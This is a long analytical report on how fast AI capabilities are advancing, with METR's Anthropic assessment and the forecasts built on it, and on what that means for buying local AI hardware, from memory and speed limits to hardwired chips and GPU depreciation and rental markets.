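METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the best outside evidence of how much AI speeds up research in practice. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that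 AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The main published measurement is a 1.9-fold rise in the growth of Anthropic's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. That lower estimate may be more relevant to a firm that can use any developer's models.

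Much of the apparent acceleration also comes from models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, in an otherwise steady pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much less plausible.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, which are the parts a forecaster would most want to check. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that there were redactions. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader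 who saw everything might still be unsure.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's separate threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

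### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work in October. A main finding of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Decrypt (2026), a technology news site, reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

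During this time, the share of code changes at Google in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International. If writing code had been the main bottleneck, such a large change should have shown up in the index, perhaps after a delay. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work gets no faster, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output.

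METR's Thomas Kwa has applied similar reasoning to Anthropic. If the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, the company's code output could not have risen more than about twofold, but Anthropic reports a much larger rise. Kwa infers from his model that researchers have probably become much more productive overall, though some of his colleagues disagree. Another objection is that easier coding may only let a company try more ideas, not make it better at finding good ones.

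On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark and the October report could both be true, although they seem to conflict. AI may now be doing work that Google needs just to keep its index rising at the old rate, because each further improvement is harder. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to the weeks after the report, when Google released several Gemini 4 models. Without newer figures, the October finding is better evidence about the pace than a general remark in an interview.

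### The sceptics and the AI Futures Project

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. To simplify, suppose each improvement leads to another one a fifth as large. An initial gain of 1 then brings a further 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, so the gains shrink toward zero and total 1.25. The feedback sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Naam expects diminishing returns to keep it well below that point, and thinks developers may need better AI just to maintain today's pace.

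By contrast, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The term means AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. The forecasters also put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

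METR's assessment was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI currently speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Naam, writing in September before the assessment came out, relied partly on OpenAI's data, which he reads as showing a weak feedback loop. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether Anthropic's experience is typical.

The AI Futures Project and Naam also disagree about what happens next. One of the project's methods extends the recent rise in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line, which gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends employees' reports of how much AI helps them, which gives mid-2028. Naam would expect returns to diminish before either trend reached that level.

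A forecast for a particular year seems too precise for this evidence. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and the group could not firmly establish why the model was wrong. It then fed the surprising number back into the same model, which is one source of the new forecast. Naam admits that his estimate is fragile too, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But even he expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology. He and the AI Futures Project mostly disagree about whether fast progress will become explosive, so neither gives a buyer much reason to expect a plateau soon.

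The AI100 panel is more cautious about scaling, though less so than the headline about running out of road suggests. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's twelve main conclusions. The panel writes that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints" and that this is moving the frontier towards reasoning and more computation per answer. It also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace holds. The panel is describing a change in where progress comes from and does not forecast that progress will stop. Constantin reports that the panel expects smaller models and longer reasoning to play a larger part. Smaller models would suit an office machine, but longer reasoning would make its answers slower because its speed is limited.

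### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have little effect on the trend. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length. That is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The AI Futures Project also calls for an industry-wide pause, so it has no obvious reason to understate the effect.

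Amodei also announced that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could affect customers sooner than the training delay. If several companies did the same, the models a firm can rent would stop improving for a while, even as the best models inside the laboratories kept improving. Open-weight developers outside the arrangement could keep publishing models, so those a firm runs on its own hardware might partly catch up with those it can rent. An agreement among all leading developers, including those in China, could slow progress much more, but none exists.

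### The next two to five years

None of the known limits on inputs looks likely to stop progress over the next two years. Spending growth could slow, and a financial crash could slow it abruptly, but developers would still have the computing power they had already bought and could keep improving their algorithms. The best ECI score is now 174. If it kept rising by 14 points a year, it would reach about 202 in late 2028. At half that rate, it would reach 188, a two-year gain equal to that of a typical recent year.

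Progress three to five years from now is much harder to predict, and it could be slower or faster than the current trend. Fourfold growth in spending will almost certainly have ended, the largest training runs could be near the limits of the power supply, and developers may have used up most public text. But AI could also be doing most of the research by then, and better algorithms might make up for all of these constraints or more. A firm that buys a machine today and plans to keep it for five years faces that whole range of outcomes, whereas one that expects to recover its money in two years depends mainly on trends that are already well established.

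## How the ability of a fixed machine changes

Over the past two years, better models have made some machines far more useful than when their owners bought them, although the hardware's memory and speed stayed the same. Other devices have gained little or nothing, either because one model is built into the chip or because new models need more memory than the device has.

### Memory

A model's parameters take up as much memory as their number multiplied by the size of each one. There are 8 bits in a byte, so a 16-bit parameter takes 2 bytes and a 4-bit parameter takes half a byte. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that gives:

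- 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB at 16 bits
- 70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB at 4 bits

At 16 bits per parameter, this model is too big even for the original DGX Spark with 128 GB, but at 4 bits it fits on the 64 GB version. Real 4-bit files average slightly more than 4 bits per parameter because they keep some parameters at higher precision. Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, or 38 GB for this model.

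The machine also needs memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text. For 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache and another 2 GB for other software. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB, that leaves room for a model of about 40 billion parameters. On a 24 GB card, the limit is about 27 billion.

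Long documents and long reasoning lower these limits. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to about 16 GB and leave room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. A 30-page contract is also roughly 20,000 tokens, so a firm should repeat this calculation with its own documents. Some newer models have a more compact cache, which leaves more room for parameters.

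### Speed

To write one token, the machine has to read from memory every parameter that the model uses for that token. This sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the machine can read from memory each second, which is 546 GB on Apple's M4 Max laptops. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads about 40 GB per token, which limits it to about 14 tokens a second on such a laptop. The article gives an actual speed of 8 to 12.

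That calculation is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but the machine reads far less per token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. It takes up 63 GB, but the machine reads less than 3 GB per token, which raises the limit to about 200 tokens a second. On the M4 Max it actually generates 40 to 60, so other work, such as computation and reading the cache, must be slowing it down. It is still about five times as fast as the dense model, despite having more parameters.

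Speed matters more now that models reason at length. An answer of 20,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 10 tokens a second and about 7 minutes at 50. The article also reports that speed falls by 30% to 50% once the text is longer than about 10,000 tokens. If several employees use the machine at once, it can read the parameters once to produce everyone's next token. This raises total output but doesn't make each person's answer arrive sooner.

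### Two years on a 128 GB laptop

The article on the laptop lists the best open-weight model at each of five dates between May 2024 and May 2026. To qualify, a model had to fit into the 128 GB of memory in the most expensive MacBook Pro and write at least 5 tokens a second. The models scored 10, 16, 14, 33 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table shows three of them and Qwen3.6 27B, which came second in May 2026.

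| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (May 2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | about 40 GB | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B (October 2025) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 63 GB | 33 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (May 2026) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (May 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 81 GB | 47 |

The article's doubling time of 10.7 months means little because the index has no natural zero. Adding 20 to every score would lengthen the doubling time to about 21 months. It also doesn't work as a forecast, because doubling every 10.7 months would give a score of 102 by May 2027. The index has a maximum of 100, and the article's own forecast for that date is about 75.

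Quantization also makes the comparison less exact, because the scores come from uncompressed models on providers' servers, while the laptop runs compressed copies. To fit DeepSeek V4 Flash into 81 GB, a programmer who publishes as antirez compressed most of its parameters to about 2 bits each. According to the article, this lowers the score by slightly more than the one to three points usually lost to 4-bit compression. DeepSeek leads Qwen3.6 27B by only one point, so Qwen, the smaller model, may well be the better one on the laptop, with a real score of 43 to 45.

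The dip from 16 to 14 in March 2025 can't be right, since the older model was still available. The article also seems to leave out the first reasoning models that fitted on a laptop. Epoch AI's data, which use an earlier version of the same index, include a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from January 2025. It scored 41, compared with 26 for Qwen2.5 32B and 30 for GPT-4o, so progress was probably smoother than the jump from 14 to 33 suggests.

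None of this casts much doubt on the main finding. A model that scores 43 is still far better than one that scores 10, and a buyer didn't need a new laptop to run it. The article's figures come from a faster MacBook each time Apple released one, but the 2023 model has as much memory as the later ones and a bandwidth of 400 GB a second. By the formula above, it can run Qwen3.6 27B at up to about 27 tokens a second, compared with 10 for Llama 3 70B. Someone who bought it in 2023 can now run a better model that generates each token faster, though it writes many more tokens before it answers.

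For the firm considering a 64 GB DGX Spark, the most relevant model in the table is Qwen3.6 27B, which fits easily. DeepSeek V4 Flash doesn't fit on that machine, and gpt-oss-120B would leave almost no room for a cache. In May 2026, then, halving the memory lowered the score a buyer could get on this index by about one point.

### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

The laptop study compares new models only with older ones on similar hardware. Epoch AI compared them with the best models of the day, and estimated that models that fit on a top gaming card trail by 6 to 12 months. At each date, it took the best open model that would fit on the card and the best model of any kind. It then fitted a straight line to each group and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

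The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of academic subjects) and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

On LM Arena, where people pick which of two answers they prefer, the lag was 12.4 months. The longer lag fits Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small models to the tests, since it is harder to prepare a model for whatever users ask than for a published test. But Arena scores also depend on style and tone, so the longer lag doesn't prove that developers do this.

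On Arena, the small models were also catching up with the frontier, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80. If both trends continued, the small models would overtake the frontier within about two years. That is implausible, so such short trends are weak evidence of future progress.

Epoch AI allowed for a text of only 8,000 tokens, which overstates what the card can do when a reasoning model needs more. It also required the whole model to fit in the card's memory. This understates what the card can do, because an owner who keeps part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory can run a better model, though more slowly.

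The estimate is getting old, since the newest models in its data are from August 2025. Later evidence suggests that the gap hasn't widened much. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag for open-weight models of any size at 5 to 22 months, and since January 2026 their lag on the ECI has been about four months. Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on a gaming card, is also nearly as good as the best model for a machine with four times the memory. Neither comparison directly measures how far the best model for a gaming card lags behind the closed models of late 2026.

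### Capability per parameter

A fixed machine improves when developers get more out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this happens. They defined the capability density of a model as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to reach the same test scores. If a model with 3 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 9 billion would, its density is 9 divided by 3, or 3.

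To find the effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained a family of small reference models and fitted a scaling law that predicts loss from size. They then fitted an S-curve that predicts test scores from loss. They ran both steps backwards to convert scores into equivalent sizes for 29 open base models, using five common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density found so far at each date grew exponentially, by about 0.7% a day, so it doubled every 3.3 months. At that pace, developers can match a leading model with half as many parameters about three months later. For example, MiniCPM, which has 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral 7B after about four months.

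A later version of the densing law paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covered 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to the write-up of a talk by Ahmad Osman, *The Desktop Frontier* (2026). Osman, who runs a company that helps customers install local models, predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM 5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. GLM 5.2, one of the best open-weight models, has 744 billion parameters. Matching it with the 40 billion that fit on the card would take about 4.2 halvings, or 15 months at the published rate. His forecast is therefore about three months later than the densing law implies.

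That extension of the law is doubtful. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so estimating the effective size of a big model means extrapolating far beyond that. The law also tracks record-setting models on five public tests, where tuning to benchmarks would inflate the trend most. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the tests.

Epoch AI's data contain an example of that dependence. In August 2025 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan 4B, which has 4.2 billion parameters. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as the 62% of the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from January. By that measure, the number of parameters needed for the same ability halved about three times in under seven months, faster than the densing law predicts. On MMLU-Pro, however, Hunyuan 4B scored 52% and the DeepSeek model 74%. A buyer who looked only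 at GPQA Diamond would have thought that a model one eighth the size was just as good.

### Facts take up room

One reason for such differences is that a model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it has to store facts. Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened.

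Among 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Size alone explained 91% of the variation. Li then tested whether newer models answered more accurately than older ones of the same size. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement.

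Li cites earlier research that found models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By the densing law, a model of about 0.6 billion parameters in May 2026 should match a 70-billion-parameter model from May 2024. The smaller model might match the larger one on reasoning tests, but it could hold at most about 0.3 GB of facts, while the larger model has room for 17 to 35 GB.

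Li's questions are deliberately obscure, so the result doesn't mean that a small model lacks ordinary knowledge. Li also takes the densing law for reasoning from the earlier work without retesting it. But the split between reasoning and facts agrees with other evidence. The write-up of Osman's talk compares Qwen3.6 27B with Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 15 times as many parameters. The small model did better on some programming tests, but the large one did better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

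For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicts knowledge better than the number used for each token. A machine's memory therefore sets a fairly firm limit on how much knowledge its model can store, and the owner can't count on later releases to raise it. The owner can work around the limit by giving the model the relevant documents. When the firm reviews a contract, the model already has the contract's text, and a search program can add the statutes and past agreements that bear on it. These documents take up memory in the cache, which leaves less for parameters.

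### Absolute gain and distance from the frontier

Some experienced users think this progress is irrelevant. One is David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the programming framework Ruby on Rails and is chief technology officer of the software company 37signals. In *Local LLMs are how nerds now justify a big computer* (2025), he called local models "vastly behind" the ones available for rent. He argued that developers who try local models soon go back to rented ones for most of their work, so they don't need a computer with 128 GB of memory. He had switched from his own $2,000 desktop to a $500 mini PC and hardly noticed the difference.

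Osman draws the opposite conclusion from the same field. He says that until July 2025 no local model worked properly inside a programming agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. GLM 4.5 Air, one of the first that did, needed at least four RTX 3090 cards or one much more expensive professional card. He now runs a better model on a single RTX 3090, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Epoch AI's memory formula makes that plausible, since a 27-billion-parameter model just fits in the card's 24 GB if the text is short. But Osman gives no test results for his comparisons, and his company benefits if people buy hardware.

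The two men are mostly talking about different things. Osman measures how much the models that a given card can run have improved, and Heinemeier Hansson measures how far they are behind the best model he can rent. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year and the models on an office machine follow a year behind. After three years, the machine's owner can run a model 42 points better than the original one, but the best model for rent is still 14 points ahead.

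Whether the machine's own gains or its distance from the frontier models matters more depends on the work. If GPT-5, released in August 2025, is good enough for the firm's contracts, and a lag of 6 to 12 months holds, the firm's own machine could do the job at some point between February and August 2026, and the remaining gap would hardly matter. If the firm takes on programming projects that grow as models improve, the gap would affect its work every day, however much its own machine had gained.

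Heinemeier Hansson's verdict on quality is out of date because he wrote in November 2025, five months before Qwen3.6 27B came out. His reason for not buying a large machine holds up better, because a programmer who can rent a stronger model at an acceptable price will usually do so unless the code has to stay in the office.

### Chips with one model built in

Taalas gave up all these later gains for speed in its HC1 chip. An ordinary machine is limited by how fast it can read parameters from memory. Taalas built the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B into the chip's transistors, so the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. To match the HC1's 17,000 tokens a second, a conventional machine would have to read about 4 GB of parameters for each token, which requires a bandwidth of about 70,000 GB a second. That is more than a hundred times the bandwidth of the newest laptop in the study. The HC1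 can generate a 20,000-token answer in little more than a second.

The chip also uses little energy. An HC1 card draws about 200 watts, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). At full speed for one user, it generates a million tokens in 59 seconds and uses about 3.3 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in 20 minutes. A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts. Taalas calls the HC1 a "Technology Demonstrator" on its product page, so these figures describe a prototype more than a product the firm could order for its office.

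The number of parameters a chip can hold is another constraint. The HC1 holds 8 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives a target of about 20 billion for the next chip, the HC2. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 HC2 chips. Bajic planned to have a frontier model running on HC2 chips this winter. A customer who wanted to change that model would have to replace every chip that holds part of it.

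Taalas argues that an old model is good enough for many customers. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), Bajic said the chips make economic sense if a customer keeps the same model for about three months or longer. He pointed out that businesses were still using GPT-3.5 heavily, and that users complained when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. His colleague Paresh Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as having Taalas put it on chips, so a developer could easily afford new chips for each release.

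The case is reasonable for a company that runs one model for millions of people. With a two-month turnaround and three months of use, the model is five months old by the time the cards are replaced, and about 6 points behind on the ECI at the recent pace. If the customer keeps the cards for three years, the model ends up more than three years old and about 44 points behind. A data centre operator might accept the short cycle, but an office or household rarely replaces a device every few months.

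In February 2026, The Next Platform added that major releases were getting further apart, which would also favour fixed chips. That claim hasn't held up well. OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 Astra during the rest of the year.

A stronger argument is that some jobs don't change. A device that turns speech into text or sorts incoming mail into ten categories may need no improvement once it makes few enough mistakes. An old model that answers at once could be better for such a job than a new one that takes ten seconds. The HC1 would be a poor choice for contract review because its model is too weak.

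### Chips built for one architecture

Some chips can load any model of a certain design, which places them between a general machine and a chip that runs only one model. The American start-up Etched announced one called Sohu in 2024, built for transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. Such a chip gains from better training and denser models just as a graphics card does, but it would lose its value if developers moved to a design it can't run. Some developers have already replaced parts of the transformer with methods that need less computation to handle long texts, so this is a real risk over a five-year life, though nobody can say how large.

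The large chip makers are limiting the risk by combining specialised chips with general ones. AMD plans to do this with Taalas's technology, and NVIDIA pairs the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for producing tokens quickly, with its Vera Rubin systems. The general processors can run new kinds of model, and the specialised ones handle the work they are fast at. An office that buys a single small machine can't spread the risk this way.

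### Phones with too little memory

Even a recent phone can be unable to run new AI features. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple announced in June 2024, needed 8 GB of memory. The iPhone 15, Apple's newest standard model at the time, has 6 GB and never got them.

iOS 27, which Apple released in September 2026, runs on every iPhone that could run the previous version. But Apple's most advanced on-device model needs at least 12 GB of memory, according to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026). In August, the only iPhones with that much were the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models. The standard iPhone 17, then less than a year old, has 8 GB. TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* (2026) notes that this was the first time Apple had given phones with Apple Intelligence different features depending on their memory.

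The loss is small so far. The iPhone 17's 8GB limit keeps it from getting two Siri features, more expressive voices and more accurate dictation (MacRumors, *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features*, 2026). Storage is another limit, because Apple Intelligence takes up a growing amount of it (Christoffel, *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, 2026). Apple also restricts some features, including camera tools, to newer phones (Shanklin, *5 noteworthy iOS 27 features you can't get on older iPhones*, 2026).

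Under the densing law, the opposite should have happened, since a model of the same quality needs less memory each year. Apple evidently used part of that progress to offer a better model that needs more memory. It also decides which model its assistant uses, so owners can't substitute a smaller one. The firm with a DGX Spark can choose among all the open-weight models, but it too depends on developers continuing to release good ones that fit in the machine's memory.

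When a phone can't run a model itself, Apple runs the model on its servers. In June, T3's *While iOS 27 will run on older iPhones* predicted that most of the new features would reach these phones that way, with slower results and only with a data connection. An office can similarly keep routine work on its own machine and rent a larger model for jobs the machine can't handle.

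## What the market pays for older AI chips

Owners of data-centre chips can find out what their older chips are worth more easily than a firm with one office machine can, because they rent the chips out by the hour and the rent follows the market. They still disagree about how long a chip lasts, partly because people mean different periods by it. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks or its maker stops supporting it. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its books. Its economic life ends when the rent for an hour no longer exceeds the cost of providing that hour.

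### Physical life

A much-repeated claim that these chips, usually called graphics processing units (GPUs), survive only one to three years of heavy use comes from a supposed Alphabet architect whose name Tom's Hardware could not verify. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) instead used replacement data from Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois. Delta ran 448 A100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, and replaced six GPUs in total. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100.

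These rates are based on replacements of about four A100s and two H100s. Two replacements in so short a time are consistent with a true H100 rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year, at 95% confidence. Even at 3%, 83% of the cards would still work after six years if the rate did not rise with age.

Delta also uses its chips less heavily than a commercial operator would. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports average utilisation of about 51% for most of the A100s and 20% for the newly installed H100s, based on logs from January 2022 to May 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older V100s at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and Zeoli reports that only 0.4% had an uncorrectable memory error. But the Oak Ridge figure covers a rare kind of fault, since memory on Delta went more than 30 times as long between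 errors as the rest of the hardware.

Temporary faults are much more common. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every hundred cards. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, most of which end with a restart, so this is not the 9% failure rate that some people quote. Such faults still cost money. Delta's machines were available 99.5% of the time, and Cui and colleagues estimate that a large operator would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover for the faults.

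Cloud companies have usually retired chips that still worked. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft retired the V100 a year earlier, after eight years, when Nvidia had just dropped that chip's generation from new versions of its programming software. A card bought two years after launch was in service for two years less, so six to nine years is a reasonable range for service life.

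### Accounting life

A company that buys $1 billion of servers and writes them off evenly over six years records a cost of $167 million a year. If it wrote them off over three years instead, it would record $333 million a year, and its reported profit in each of those years would be $167 million lower for the same spending. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the write-off periods from the companies' latest annual reports, none of which lists AI chips separately from other servers.

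| Company | Life of servers in the accounts | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, some servers 5 | 5 to 6 years in 2024, some back to 5 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | most servers extended to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | none stated |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | none stated |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in 2023 |

On 1 January 2025, Meta lengthened the period over which it depreciates servers, while Amazon shortened its own. The changes added $2.59 billion to Meta's net income that year and reduced Amazon's by $1.0 billion. Amazon gave the faster pace of AI development as its reason. Its decision is the stronger evidence of how long servers stay useful because it lowered the company's own reported profit.

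In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, whose fund had disclosed a bet against Nvidia's shares, accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thought it was wrong to depreciate chips over five or six years when Nvidia releases a new design about every year. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports the replies. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Mike Intrator, who heads the chip-rental company CoreWeave, said that when the contract on a batch of H100s ended, they were rented out again at 95% of the old price. In August 2026 he added that CoreWeave had rented out A100s on a contract that runs into 2029.

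Kress's reply doesn't really answer the criticism, since a chip can be in use all day and still rent for a third of its old price. Amazon launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by Zeoli's figures it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Intrator's figure is more relevant, but it covers only one batch. One-year H100 contracts were near their lowest price when that batch was renewed, so the old contract's price was probably already low, or the customer had reasons to stay. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recommends checking how much the two parties to such a renewal depend on each other. CoreWeave got about 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, which it also lists as a competitor.

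Zeoli thinks six years is about right but that the companies spread the cost wrongly over those years. His example is an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time at a running cost of $0.40 an hour. At the market rates that followed, it nets $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third, and he assumes about $12,000 a year after that. Half of the six-year total comes in the first two years, but the companies record the same $6,667 of depreciation every year, so early profits look too high and later ones too low. Burry seems to have been wrong about how soon the chips would stop earning, but early profits can be overstated even when a chip lasts six years.

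The example also starts at a very good time to own an H100, and its buyer recovered the $40,000 in about a year and a half. A buyer who paid the same in October 2025 and rented out the card for $1.70 an hour, the going rate for a one-year contract, would have netted about $8,000 a year and needed five years to recover the money.

Lenders try not to depend on the resale value of chips. Zeoli notes that loans secured on chips usually run for three to five years, within the term of a customer's contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders accept six-year straight-line depreciation but assume that the chips will be worth nothing at the end, and they rely mainly on the contracted revenue as security.

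### Rents in 2026

An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023 and about $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts, which are cheaper than short rentals, reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the contract price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, and chips available without a contract sold out. Most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips arrived.

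Rental prices for newer chips rose much more. Ornn, a company that sells price data, publishes an index of completed rentals. The spring figures below come from the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, and the autumn figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a report posted on a Chinese investors' forum. The November peaks are calculated from the price falls listed in that report. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation.

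| Rent per hour | Early March | April | November peak | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $2.03 | $3.15 | $7.77 | $6.53 |
| B200 | $2.31 | $4.95 | $9.95 | $9.07 |

The rent for an H200 nearly quadrupled in eight months, three years after Nvidia announced the chip. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that rent for the older A100 also rose, by 20% between March and September, while the share of available A100s that were rented went from 74% to 90%.

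Contract prices are a better guide than advertised prices to what an owner earns. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was 29% higher at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two samples rather than discounts. But SemiAnalysis explains that most rentals run under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and that providers often leave a posted price the same for months and then change it in one jump.

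Nearly everyone who publishes or quotes these figures has a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis sells price data and also arranges rentals. Ornn sells price forecasts as well as the index. Silicon Data sells data on the resale market, and HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) reports that the company's figures show B200s reselling at 158% of their original price. Bank of America and Citi have invested in Silicon Data, according to the website for its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. These interests are more a reason to be careful with forecasts and flattering comparisons than to doubt that rents rose.

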